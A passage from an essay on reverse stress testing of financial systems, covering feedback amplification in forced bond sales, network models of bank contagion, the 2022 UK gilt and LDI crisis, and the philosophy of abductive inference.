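| k | Total rise for each point of starting rise | Starting rise that wipes out the funds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.67 points |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.08 |

If k is 1 or more, each rise causes another at least as large, and the formula no longer applies. The spiral would stop only when the funds had nothing left to sell, or when someone with enough money, such as a central bank, decided to buy.

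A modest increase in borrowing can bring k close to 1. A fund that keeps its leverage constant at L has to sell L − 1 pounds of bonds for every pound it loses. Suppose the funds hold the same £60 billion of bonds with £15 billion of equity, so their leverage is 4. They now sell £36 billion per point instead of £24 billion, and k is 0.9. The rise needed to wipe them out falls from 1.67 points to 1.25 without reactions, and from 0.67 to 0.125 with them.

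When k is near 1, a small error in it can make a forecast badly wrong. With the original funds and a starting rise of 0.05 points, the predicted total is half a point if k is 0.9 and a full point if k is 0.95. A reverse test works somewhat better because it calculates the starting rise that causes failure, 1.67 × (1 − k), and an error of 0.05 in k always changes that by about 0.08 points. This may still be half the calculated rise, but the analyst will know that the margin of safety is tiny either way.

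Analysts who rely on historical data can miss an increase in k. Suppose the funds held only £20 billion of bonds, at the same leverage, when the data were collected. Then k was 0.2, and the funds' sales made each rise in yields only 1.25 times as large. Sparviero and Viola's method, for example, would miss the effect of the funds' growth, because it includes other firms' reactions only as they affected past prices. But an analyst who adds a reaction rule to such data can count the same sales twice, because the recorded yields already include the effect of past sales.

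The same arithmetic applies outside finance. In the earlier loop of blocked and resent payments, k is the number of further genuine payments the fraud detector blocks for each one already blocked. If k is 0.8, an update that at first wrongly blocks 1,000 payments ends up blocking 5,000 in total.

### Adding up everyone's plans

The simplest way to include reactions is to collect firms' plans and add them up. Here is another invented example, in which two banks and an insurer have each said what they would do after yields rose by one point:

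| | Bank A | Bank B | Insurer C | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bonds | Sell £5bn | Sell £7bn | Buy £3bn | £9bn of sales without a buyer among the three |
| Bank A's lending to Bank B | Cut by £4bn | Raise by £3bn | – | £7bn gap between the two plans |

Each plan looks sensible alone, but Bank B is counting on a loan from a bank that intends to take money back from it. One can see this problem without a theory of behaviour.

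The table needs to include the amounts banks plan to sell. The ECB's table of management actions gives only the share of banks that planned each action, which is not enough to tell whether the combined sales would be too large for the market. Under the Basel Committee's Principle 11, each bank should consider that other institutions may be taking similar steps to reduce their risks, but only an authority could collect the amounts.

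Each firm also wrote its plan assuming that the others would do nothing, so the table covers only the first round of reactions. An authority could show the totals to the firms, let them revise their plans, and repeat this until the plans stopped changing. That would be slow with 110 banks, and firms might still behave differently in a real crisis.

### Putting a reaction rule in the loss function

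Analysts can instead give a computer a rule for how each firm reacts. For a starting shock x, the computer works out every firm's loss and applies the rule to find what each firm sells or stops lending. It calculates how this changes prices and funding, works out the new losses, and repeats these steps until the losses stop changing. L(x) is the final loss. The backward search works as before, although each calculation of L(x) takes longer.

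The form of the rule for how institutions react can matter as much as its strength. *Systemic-risk-efficient asset allocation* (2018) simulates what happens when one bank goes bankrupt and the sale of its bonds pushes down prices. In a moderate version, the other banks sell only if their leverage goes above 33. In an extreme version, they sell after any loss to get back to their original leverage. According to the paper, the extreme version may be more drastic than real behaviour.

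The hypothetical funds followed the extreme rule. Suppose they instead tolerate leverage of up to five. They then sell nothing until yields have risen by 0.83 points, so a starting rise of 0.67 points, which wiped them out before, costs them only £8 billion. Beyond 0.83 points, they have to sell £48 billion for each further point that yields rise, which makes k equal to 1.2. If they again sell at the final price, a starting rise of 0.82 points would cost them about half their equity, and a rise of 0.84 points would cost them all of it.

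The looser rule makes the funds safer against moderate shocks, but outcomes worsen abruptly once a shock passes a certain size. The data contain no warning of this because the funds never react to ordinary movements in yields.

### Searching a whole network

Central banks and other authorities have the data to search for failures across many institutions at once, but academic researchers often have less data.

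Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, looked for the smallest shocks that would make each of 44 large European banks lose at least 10% of its equity. They had found no earlier reverse test of this kind for a network of banks that lend to one another. In their model, a loan to another bank loses value in proportion to the borrower's loss of equity:

hᵢ(t) = β Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + uᵢ(t)

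Here hᵢ(t) is the share of its equity that bank i has lost by time t, and uᵢ(t) is the part of that loss from outside the network. Λᵢⱼ is bank i's loan to bank j, divided by bank i's equity, and β sets how strongly losses spread. If β is 1 and a bank has lent half its equity to a borrower that loses 10% of its equity, the bank loses 5% of its own.

The amplification in the whole network depends on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix βΛ. If every bank has lent the same multiple of its equity to the others, λ is β times that multiple and plays the same role as k. A lasting outside loss of u eventually becomes u/(1 − λ). With λ at 0.5, an outside loss of 5% is enough to reach the 10% target.

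When λ is above 1, losses keep growing, and the shock needed to reach the target shrinks exponentially as the researchers allow more time. They report that it also shrinks towards zero when λ is below 1, only more slowly. But this is because they measure the size of a shock by adding up the squares of its changes over time. Ten steps of 0.5% count as a tenth of the size of one step of 5%, although the bank loses the same amount.

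The smallest shocks also fell on fewer banks as λ rose. With λ at 1.5, shocks to five banks caused about 70% of the final losses, according to the main text, although a caption gives 50% for ten banks. By either figure, the losses were far more concentrated than when the researchers chose the banks at random. They then added 5% to the banks' total capital. When λ was above 1, giving most of the extra capital to the banks that the search had singled out worked better than raising every bank's capital by 5%. When λ was below 1, how the capital was distributed made little difference.

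The ranking of banks was fairly stable. When the researchers randomly changed the banks' equity by up to 10%, a bank moved 0.8 places on average and never more than six. But they did not know who had lent to whom, so they used an algorithm to spread each bank's total lending and borrowing for 2015 across all the other banks. Real banks lend to only some of the others. The researchers also tried a range of values for λ, so the results show how vulnerability depends on amplification rather than how vulnerable these banks were in 2015.

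Grigat and Caccioli's target requires every bank to lose at least 10%, so it also excludes serious crises, such as one that destroys five banks but barely affects the rest. The banks in the model don't react to losses either. Their loans lose value automatically, and they neither sell assets nor stop lending. Grigat and Caccioli acknowledge this, and later researchers have added such reactions.

Baes and Schaanning (2023), in *Reverse stress testing*, first worked out the best way for banks to sell assets after a given shock. They then used an algorithm to search for the shocks that would cause the most contagion even if banks responded this way. Their data came from the EU's 2016 stress test. Banks that sold less skilfully would presumably lose more, so nobody can dismiss these scenarios by saying the banks in the model behaved foolishly.

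An ECB discussant of an earlier draft noted that the researchers had selected 400 scenarios in which forced sales caused losses of more than €40 billion. The discussant wanted a better justification for that threshold and more attention to whether the scenarios were plausible. Implausible scenarios are a common risk when a search selects for the greatest damage, because that criterion doesn't favor likely shocks over absurd ones.

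In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) draw scenarios from the historical distribution of economic shocks to keep them plausible. Their model covers about 90 euro area banks, which make up around 70% of the sector. The economy affects the banks, and the banks' lending affects the economy in turn. The researchers ran many simulations starting from the end of 2022 and examined those in which the banks' combined CET1 ratio was lowest at the end.

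The worst scenarios depended on the time horizon. Over three years, they were ordinary recessions with low inflation. Over one year, they combined weak growth with a jump in inflation, while central banks raised interest rates and share and bond prices fell. Inflation also made banks lend more in cash terms, which lowered their CET1 ratios further because they had the same capital to cover more loans. Someone who expected bank trouble to come from a standard recession could easily miss the one-year scenarios.

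The probability that the combined ratio would fall from 15.2% to 10% was 0.2% after one year but between 1% and 5% after three, partly because the amplification takes time. In the worst 1% of simulations, the ratio was −3.2% or lower after five years. This result is so extreme partly because the model does not let banks raise new capital or governments rescue them. Leaving out reactions can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide it.

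### Six banks that respond to one another

*From Stress to Strategy* (Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, goes furthest in modelling how banks respond to one another. It covers Canada's six largest banks, which hold more than 93% of the country's banking assets. In the model, each bank wants a high return but becomes more cautious as it nears its regulatory limits. When banks sell the same asset, its price falls, which changes what other banks want to do. For each quarter, the model finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no bank could gain by changing only its own.

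The researchers simulated 10,000 possible paths for the economy over two years. They defined systemic stress as at least two banks coming within half a percentage point of their minimum capital ratio, or falling below it. This happened in 280 simulations. They then grouped these by what had happened in the economy. At the end of the two years:

| Group | Share of stressed simulations | What happened |
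|---|---|---|
| Economic slowdown | 65% | Output fell well below its trend |
| House price correction | 23% | House prices were weak, but the economy grew faster than its trend |
| "Dutch disease" | 12% | Oil prices and the Canadian dollar rose, and the economy again grew faster than its trend |

The researchers argue that conventional tests would miss the last two groups because their designers start with a recession. They suggest that the third group arises because a strong Canadian dollar makes it harder for companies that earn US dollars to repay their loans. This is their interpretation, since the model has no equation for that effect. A one-year test would have missed almost all the systemic stress, which appeared within a year in only one simulation in 10,000.

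This is good evidence that a backward search can find unfamiliar triggers, but the researchers had already built the interaction itself into the model, by letting banks' sales affect prices and other banks' choices. It's also unclear how much these reactions contributed to finding the two unusual groups. One way to check would be to rerun the 10,000 simulations with each bank's portfolio fixed and see which groups remained.

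In a separate set of 1,000 simulations, the six banks' total lending was fairly stable until the weakest bank's capital ratio fell to about half a point above the minimum, and then lending dropped sharply. As with the funds that tolerated leverage of up to five, the effects of small shocks were a poor guide to the effects of a larger one.

Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro acknowledge that the model's quarterly data keep it from properly capturing a shortage of cash, which can develop within a quarter. The earlier hypothetical bank's overnight lenders, for example, could leave and ruin it between one step of the model and the next. The model also leaves out the choices of investment funds and insurers, so sales by leveraged funds could not start a crisis in it.

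### The objection that reaction rules are guesses

A sceptic could say that all these results depend on made-up rules. Nobody knows exactly what a fund manager will do in a crisis, and the formula shows that a small error in k can change the answer a great deal. On this view, a bank that tests only itself at least avoids treating guesses about others' behaviour as knowledge.

But holding other firms' behaviour fixed is also a guess. It sets k to 0, which is probably a worse guess than 0.6 for funds whose rules require them to sell.

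Researchers can also estimate reactions from past behaviour. Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro chose the settings that best reproduced how the six banks changed their balance sheets between 2015 and 2025. This is better than inventing the settings, but none of the six banks failed in those years, so the data contain little evidence of how the others would react if one did.

A backward search offers another way to deal with the uncertainty. Analysts can fix the starting shock, treat the strength of the reaction as the unknown, and ask how strong it would have to be to cause failure. For the invented funds, the answer is k = 1 − s/1.67. If they sell £24 billion of bonds per point, this gives the price effect needed:

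| Starting rise in yields | k needed to wipe out the funds | Effect on yields of each £1bn sold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.1 | 0.4 basis points |
| 1 point | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 points | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 points | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 points | 0.94 | 3.9 |

Analysts then only have to judge whether the reaction could plausibly be that strong, rather than predict it exactly. If past sales usually moved yields by between 2 and 3 basis points per £1 billion, a starting rise of one percentage point would wipe out the funds at any figure in that range. A starting rise of 0.1 points would wipe them out only if the effect were well above the range. At half a point, the outcome depends on where in the range the true figure lies, so better data would help most there.

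They can also ask people in the market. By the time the invented funds have lost all their equity, they have sold all their bonds, for £40 billion at the lower price. A dealer may have no opinion about k but a good idea of who would buy £40 billion of long-term bonds in a week, and whether those buyers would be losing money too. Fund managers could say how much cash they have and how long they could wait before selling.

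The main danger is judging a crisis reaction by what happens in normal markets. An estimate based on sales of £1 billion may be far too low for sales of £40 billion, because the usual buyers run out of money or wait for a lower price. Something similar happened to British pension funds in 2022. Analysts should therefore look for reasons why k might rise during the crisis before they dismiss a high value as implausible.

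This approach also tests only how strong a reaction is. If dealers stopped quoting prices altogether, no number of basis points per £1 billion would represent that, and the analysts would need a new rule.

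## The 2022 gilt market crisis as a test of the method

In September 2022, a spiral of bond sales much like the invented one began in the market for gilts (UK government bonds). The Bank of England stopped it by buying gilts. Officials had studied the same danger four years earlier and published their reasoning, so we can compare what a backward search could have found with what people already knew.

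### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy gilts

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, however its investments perform. The amount it needs today to keep that promise depends heavily on interest rates. Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, gives the example of a scheme that owes £100 in 40 years' time, plus inflation of 2% a year. If interest rates are 3%, the scheme needs about £68 today. If they fall to 2.5%, it needs £82.

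Long-term gilts also rise in value when interest rates fall, so lower rates do little harm to a scheme that holds enough of them. Many schemes couldn't afford enough. Cunliffe (2022), a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 5 October that more than 40% of schemes had been in deficit a year before the crisis. Gilts alone would not earn enough to close a deficit, so these schemes also wanted shares and other investments with higher returns.

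Liability-driven investment (LDI) uses borrowed money so that a pension scheme can match its promises with gilts and still invest in shares. Hall (2023), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes a scheme that needs £200 of gilts to match its promises but has only £150. It puts £100 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £100 and buys £200 of gilts. The scheme still has £50 to invest in shares.

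LDI funds borrowed mainly through repos, in which a fund sells gilts to a lender and agrees to buy them back later at a set price. A repo works like a loan with the gilts as collateral, so the lender asks for more collateral when gilt prices fall. Some funds also used interest rate swaps, contracts that lost value when rates rose and led to similar demands. Professional Pensions' *TPR responds to WPC queries on LDI and gilt market issues* reports that leveraged LDI covered just over £1 trillion of pension promises at the end of 2018 and about £1.4 trillion three years later.

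If a fund runs short of collateral, it has to sell gilts or ask its pension schemes for money. Large schemes usually had their own arrangement with a manager and could respond fairly quickly. Smaller schemes shared pooled funds, which made up 10–15% of the market, according to *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022). The manager of a pooled fund had to ask many schemes at once, and typically gave them a week or two to pay. The schemes could also refuse, because they could lose no more than they had put in. Pinter adds that a scheme that did pay would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every other investor in the fund.

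Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, show how much this separation between fund and scheme matters. Suppose a scheme has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. If it borrows £50 itself and gilt prices fall by 20%, it still has £120 of gilts against £50 of debt. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall leaves the fund with £120 of gilts against £120 of debt, which wipes out the fund's equity even though the scheme still has £70 elsewhere. A reader of the article replied that UK law seems to let schemes borrow only for temporary cash needs, so the first option may not be available to them.

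### From 23 September to 14 October

Cunliffe's letter gives a daily account of how the crisis began:

| Date | Long-term gilt yields | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 September | Up about 20 basis points | The Bank announced its latest interest rate decision |
| Friday 23 September | Up 30 | The government announced its "mini-budget", and LDI managers first told the Bank they were worried |
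| Monday 26 September | Up about 50 | Managers warned that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts |
| Tuesday 27 September | Down 20 in the morning, then up 67 by the evening | Managers said several funds would probably owe more than they owned and start winding up the next day |
| Wednesday 28 September | Down more than 100 | The Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts |

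Before that week, the largest daily rise in yields since at least 2000 had been 29 basis points. Breeden puts the total rise at 130 basis points and Cunliffe at 160, probably because they measured over different periods. The £50 billion of threatened sales compares with normal trading of about £12 billion a day in those gilts.

The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day, but bought only £3.7 billion in its first six auctions. Trouble then returned in inflation-linked gilts, which the Bank was not buying. Their 30-year yield rose by 63 basis points on 10 October, and the Bank started buying them the next day. The Bank stopped buying gilts on 14 October, as planned, after 13 days. A second letter from Cunliffe (2022) gives the total as £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of inflation-linked ones.

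Pinter estimates that LDI managers, pension schemes and insurers sold £36 billion more in gilts than they bought between 23 September and 14 October. Pinter and colleagues, who count only LDI funds, find sales of about £25 billion over five weeks. To estimate the effect on prices, they compared gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in larger and smaller amounts. At the worst point, the gilts that LDI funds held in larger amounts were about 7% cheaper. From this they estimate that LDI sales caused roughly half of the fall in gilt prices and that the government's announcement probably caused the rest.

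Much of this harm came from people doing their jobs. Lenders asked for collateral to protect themselves, managers sold gilts to repay debt, and trustees took time to approve the sale of other assets. For most schemes, higher interest rates reduced the value of pension promises more than the value of assets, so these schemes were not getting poorer in the usual sense.

### What people knew beforehand

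In 2017, the clothing retailer Next warned the Bank's agents that higher interest rates could leave LDI funds short of cash and force them to sell assets. According to Cunliffe's second letter, Next's contact thought the risk was relatively low.

The Financial Policy Committee examined a closely related risk in a Bank of England report (2018). It modelled the effect of an immediate rise in interest rates of 25, 50 or 100 basis points on 103 insurers, pension funds, investment funds and hedge funds. It calculated how much collateral each institution would owe on its interest rate derivatives, such as swaps, and whether the institution had enough cash and government bonds to pay. The combined shortfalls were £0.16 billion, £0.43 billion and £1.43 billion. The Committee concluded that there appeared to be "no major systemic vulnerability" from these payments.

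The Committee chose its largest shock with some care. Since 1990, 10-year swap rates had never risen by 100 basis points in a week, and the Committee estimated that such a rise was a 1-in-1,000 event even over a month. Cunliffe later wrote that other tests and firms' own risk management had also assumed at most 100 basis points over so short a period.

In 2019, The Pensions Regulator surveyed 137 large schemes with £697 billion of assets. LCP's *Pensions Bulletin 2019/48* (2019) describes the survey as a first look at how schemes used borrowing and managed their collateral. A common measure was "basis points to exhaustion", the rise in yields that would use up a scheme's collateral. This is a simple reverse stress test with one risk factor. The Pensions Regulator's *Market oversight* (2025) reports that by 2022 many funds could withstand a rise of about 150 basis points.

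The officials' own results suggest that they had the wrong model as well as too small a shock. The shortfall more than tripled when the shock doubled from 50 to 100 basis points. If it had kept growing at that pace, it would have reached only about £3 billion at 160 basis points. Even allowing for the growth of LDI after 2018, that is far below the £50 billion of sales that managers threatened.

The more serious omission was repo. The 2018 test covered derivatives, but the Committee said that lenders could also demand collateral on repos. Pinter found that firms with more swaps before the crisis sold more gilts during it, but this relationship became insignificant once he accounted for their repos. Firms with 1% more repo borrowing against inflation-linked gilts sold about 0.5% more gilts.

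The 2018 test also counted gilts among the liquid assets that institutions could use to meet demands, though it allowed for their lower value after a rise in interest rates. The Committee judged whether forced sales would disrupt a market by comparing the shortfall with trading in corporate bonds. In 2022, however, funds were trying to sell gilts, which the test had treated as liquid.

### What a backward search would have returned

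#### One LDI fund

For a fund, the natural failure outcome is that its debts exceed its assets. If gilts lose a share D of their value for each percentage point that yields rise, and the fund's leverage is L, it fails after a rise of roughly

1/(D × L) percentage points

If D is 20%, a fund with leverage of two can withstand 250 basis points, and one with leverage of five can withstand only 100. A fund with the usual headroom of 150 basis points would have leverage of about 3.3.

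The fund also needs time to collect money, so the analysts would have to look for a rise of 150 basis points within a week or two. That is almost exactly what threatened the funds in 2022, and the search would have found it without anyone predicting a mini-budget. But the historical record contained nothing close to it, so a firm that ranks scenarios by likelihood would probably have dropped this one.

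The outside shock needed is smaller if the analysts include the reactions of other funds. If half of the rise comes from forced sales, then k in the feedback formula is 0.5, and outside news has to raise yields by only 75 basis points. Before the crisis, the largest four-day rise since 2000 was in March 2020. It was a little less than half the rise in September 2022, so 75 basis points would have been close to the record. The scenario would still have been unusual, but not absurd. Analysts in 2021 would not have known that the right value of k was 0.5, but they could have tried several values.

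#### One pension scheme

A scheme would more naturally start from a large deficit. The obvious cause is a fall in interest rates, which makes its pension promises more expensive, but rates rose in September 2022. A search that looks only at where interest rates end up would therefore lead the trustees to examine falling rates rather than rising ones.

The danger appears in a scenario where interest rates rise and then fall again. Hall's scheme has promised pensions worth £200 and holds £100 in an LDI fund and £50 in shares, so its deficit is £50. If gilts and promises both lose half their value, the scheme owes £100, its LDI investment is worth nothing and it still has £50 in shares, so the deficit remains £50. But if the lender then takes the fund's gilts and yields return to where they started, the promises are worth £200 again and the scheme has only its shares, so the deficit is £150.

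Trustees who worked through that sequence would have learned that they could lose their protection just before they needed it. They would also have had to ask how long it takes to send money to the fund. Breeden similarly says that stress tests have to cover governance and procedures, because schemes in 2022 had assets but couldn't move them fast enough.

#### One bank that lends to the funds

The bank loses money if a fund defaults and the gilts it pledged sell for less than the loan. Because the bank can demand more collateral each day, this would happen only if the fund ran out of collateral and gilt prices fell further before the bank could sell. A sharp fall in gilt prices causes funds to run out of collateral, and when several lenders sell the gilts of failed funds at once, they push prices down further. In a fault tree, however, the two problems would look like failures of separate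 layers of protection.

A bank that looked only at its own loans would have struggled to judge how likely this was. Breeden compares the problem with Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. None of its lenders knew how large its total positions were, and they lost around $10 billion between them. The bank's analysts could have worked out that they needed to know how much the LDI funds owed to everyone else, even if they couldn't find out. They would probably also have listed collateral calls as a defence, and so overlooked that these calls would make the funds sell.

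#### The whole gilt market

A search of the whole market could start from a day when holders have to sell more long-term gilts than anyone will buy. With normal trading of about £12 billion a day, analysts would look for holders who together might need to sell several times that amount within a week.

Breeden puts the size of pooled LDI funds at about £200 billion. If that is the value of their gilts, and they had borrowed half of it, a rise of one percentage point in gilt yields would cost them about £40 billion. To restore their original leverage without new money, they would have to sell £40 billion of gilts, more than three days' normal trading volume in long-term gilts. A risk manager could find the danger with this rough calculation, without a model of the economy.

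The difficulties were getting the figures and deciding that the question was worth asking. Of the parties involved, the Bank supervised only the lenders. The Pensions Regulator supervised the schemes, the Financial Conduct Authority supervised the LDI managers, and most of the funds were outside the UK. The Committee had said in 2018 that supervisors lacked the data to measure these risks properly.

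To foresee the crisis, someone also had to consider seriously that nobody would buy gilts. That might have sounded far-fetched in 2018, but it should have sounded less so after March 2020, when hedge funds sold so many US government bonds that trading briefly broke down in one of the safest and busiest markets in the world.

### A known mechanism or an unseen combination?

There is a good case that finding this failure did not require a new method, only a forward stress test that included repos and used a shock of 200 basis points instead of 100. The 2018 report contains a diagram showing how borrowing can lead to sudden demands for cash, then to forced sales and damaged markets. Two pages after the derivatives test, it explains how pension funds used repos to buy more gilts. Fund managers told officials that they checked every day whether they had enough collateral for a period of stress.

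Reverse stress testing would still have helped, because the Committee would not have chosen the size of the shock in advance. It stopped at 100 basis points because history seemed to make testing a larger rise unnecessary. If it had started by assuming that the gilt market had stopped functioning, it would have had to work out how large a rise would cause that, and then defend its belief that such a rise could not happen.

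The opposing case is that each party had good reason to feel safe. Together, the funds and their schemes had plenty of assets. Pinter and colleagues found that the funds' debt was at most 15–20% of the combined balance sheet, even at the height of the sales. Schemes knew they could eventually pay, funds knew their investors were rich enough to rescue them, and lenders held the safest collateral in the country. The danger came from the combination of high leverage in the funds, slow payments from the schemes and a market that could absorb only a limited number of gilts a day, and no one was responsible for assessing that combination.

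This argument does not apply to every firm, because the largest could have seen the combination. Three firms made more than 70% of the sector's gilt sales to the main dealers, according to Pinter. Unlike the sixty small funds in the invented example, firms this large could not reasonably ignore their own effect on prices. A big LDI manager knew how much its funds had borrowed, how long its clients took to pay and how much it normally traded. It could have added up the sales its funds would need after a rise of one percentage point in yields and asked its traders who would buy.

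The failure was therefore mainly a combination that nobody had considered. Someone had identified each of the main components, and the Committee had even named the most important one that its test left out. The failure also involved an unexpected reaction, because bargain hunters did not steady the market as an analyst might have assumed. Pinter found that hedge funds had made money during the crisis and could probably have bought more gilts, but they bought only modest amounts, apparently because they were waiting for the best returns.

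The 2022 gilt market crisis is an encouraging case for reverse stress testing. A search that included the whole market could have found the failure, and one large manager could have found much of it alone. But it is not a very demanding test, because the searchers would have been connecting facts that people had already written down.

### Allowing for hindsight

All these searches benefit from knowing which failure to start from. In 2019, an official worried about borrowing outside the banks could also have started from the failure of a hedge fund, an insurer, a money market fund or a clearing house. Some of those would have been good choices, since hedge funds and money market funds were in trouble within a year and Archegos collapsed in 2021. A team that produced twenty scenarios, one of them involving LDI, might reasonably have worked on the other nineteen.

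The same caution applies to the warning from Next. It was right about the mechanism, but companies presumably tell the Bank's agents about many dangers that never materialise, so the warnings that came true aren't enough to judge how good such warnings are.

How bad the failure would have been is also uncertain. The £50 billion figure came from managers who badly wanted someone to buy their gilts, and the Bank described it as what their reports implied if "taken at face value". The Bank's promise to buy gilts calmed the market before it had bought much. This fits the view that fear of further sales caused much of the damage, but it also means nobody saw how far the spiral would have gone.

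In a fairer test, several teams would run backward searches of today's markets, record the failures they find and the size of the outside shock each one needs, and then leave the results unchanged for some years. Reviewers could then count the failures the teams missed as well as those they caught.

### The 2023 standard

In 2023, the Financial Policy Committee recommended a standard for LDI funds. Breeden explains in *The building blocks of resilience* that the committee had no direct power over the funds or the schemes, so it had to work through other regulators. The Pensions Regulator published guidance that April. The regulator expects trustees to use only LDI funds that can withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points and that hold an extra buffer for day-to-day movements. Trustees also need a procedure for refilling a depleted buffer within five days.

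The standard is itself a reverse stress test, since it measures how far yields would have to rise before a fund defaults. The amount of borrowing it allows depends on how sensitive the fund's bonds are to interest rates. If the bonds lose 20% of their value for each percentage point rise in yields, a buffer of 250 basis points allows leverage of about two. The bonds used in LDI have since become less sensitive, and with a loss of about 13% per point the same buffer allows leverage of about three.

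The Pensions Regulator reported in September 2025 that LDI managers had raised their buffers to about 300 basis points, twice the headroom before the crisis. The LDI market had also shrunk, from about £1.5 trillion at the end of 2021 to £0.7 trillion in March 2025. Funds remained resilient when gilt yields rose in January 2025, and LDI operations stayed normal through later volatility that year. This is reassuring, but the regulator reports no rise in that period on the scale of September 2022, so these were fairly mild tests of buffers designed for much larger rises in yields.

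Schemes are also better prepared to pay quickly. In 2025, 85% of schemes with LDI had agreed in advance which assets they would sell to raise cash, up from 80% a year earlier, and 74% let their LDI manager take money from some of their other investments. Some basic weaknesses remain. Of the 1,315 schemes that had not fully delegated these decisions, 285 had not checked since 2021 who was authorised to sign the instructions.

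The five-day rule could also create an interaction. After a large rise in yields, many schemes would have to refill their buffers in the same week, and the regulator found that they were most likely to sell bonds and diversified growth funds first. It warned that they might all try to sell similar assets at once and fail to find buyers. A test of how many basis points each fund can withstand would not reveal this problem, but the five managers that run more than 80% of LDI assets are well placed to find it by adding up the schemes' plans before a crisis.

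The LDI standard also doesn't cover everyone who borrows to buy gilts. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reports that hedge funds have bought record amounts of UK government debt and that the Bank fears a sudden sell-off. A reverse stress test that starts from a breakdown in the gilt market would now have to include hedge funds, which may have to sell for different reasons and at a different speed than LDI funds.

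## Causes that nobody has thought of

A search could have found the gilt crisis by connecting facts that officials, lenders and fund managers already knew. A search is harder when nobody has thought of an essential cause. Scientists face a similar problem because they can only choose among explanations that someone has proposed, and philosophers of science have argued about this for decades.

### From an outcome to a possible cause

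Abduction is inference from an outcome to a hypothesis that would explain it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term. His schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out, goes roughly like this:

1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

For the hypothetical bank, C is the overnight lenders' refusal to renew their loans, and A might be the failure of a rival with similar securities. Because the bank has only imagined C, the third line has to be weaker. The analysts learn that A is worth investigating, but they have no reason yet to think it has happened.

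Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that Peirce's schema introduces no new idea, because the hypothesis, A, already appears in the second line. Someone has to think of the rival's failure before anyone can reason about it. Frankfurt also considered whether Peirce meant a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing, but he rejected that reading because infinitely many hypotheses might account for a fact, and all of them would pass. The encyclopedia entry suggests in reply that only a few of them might explain the fact satisfactorily.

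The filter describes fairly well what analysts do once they have a list of causes, but it doesn't explain how a cause gets onto the list. Philosophers distinguish selective abduction, which chooses among available hypotheses, from creative abduction, which produces a new one. Gerhard Schurz, who has classified many patterns of abduction, treats them as search strategies for reaching a promising conjecture in reasonable time. The computer searches described earlier are selective, because they choose among combinations of risk factors that analysts have listed. People in a workshop can create hypotheses, though much of the time they are probably selecting from memory.

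Some new hypotheses differ more from existing ideas than others. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was departing from its predicted orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an unknown planet was responsible, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Their hypothesis was new, but it relied on a familiar kind of cause. Leverrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found one. Einstein explained the oddity in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, which no list of possible planets could have contained.

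A bank that adds another failing institution to its scenarios is doing something like what astronomers did when they explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing another planet, Neptune, without changing their theory of gravity. A week without prices is a little more like the problem of Mercury's orbit, which required a new theory. If the bank's models assume that every asset always has a price, the analysts have to change the form of the model as well as the numbers in it.

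### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for a bolder inference, in which we compare the candidate explanations and conclude that the best one is true. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best candidate may be only "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that the inference is reliable only if the best possible explanation is usually among those we have considered. Van Fraassen saw no reason to think that it usually is. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) identifies the missing premise as that no explanation we failed to think of is as good as the best one we have.

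Peter Lipton separates two premises in the argument. The first is that scientists can rank the theories they have, and will probably rank the true one highest if it is among them. The second is that they have no special ability to include the true theory among those they consider. A bank can be in the same position. When it calculates the trading desk's most likely failure, it ranks every combination of the desk's two risk factors correctly, but a correct ranking is no evidence that two factors are enough.

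One reply is to add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that the list contains the truth. Lipton made a proposal of this kind. But "none of the above" predicts nothing in particular, so nobody can judge how well it explains the evidence. In the car experiment described earlier, people also gave too little weight to "all other problems". A bank can at least hold spare capital for problems it hasn't identified.

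Lipton and Alan Musgrave also suggested accepting the best explanation only if it is good enough in its own right. This helps a scientist explain something that happened, but it helps much less with an imagined failure, which could have many causes. A housing crash would explain the hypothetical bank's collapse well, but so would its rival's failure, and finding one convincing scenario doesn't rule out others.

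Theo Kuipers's version concludes only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others considered. Similarly, a bank could report only that a housing crash is the most likely of the causes it examined. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* supports this sort of revision, arguing that the best-known defences of the original rule do nothing to answer van Fraassen.

Even a list that includes the right cause may not help if people prefer simpler ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tania Lombrozo (2007) found in experiments that people sometimes greatly overrate the probability of simple explanations compared with complicated ones. They may therefore underrate interaction failures, which usually take several steps to explain.

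### Alternatives that scientists failed to imagine

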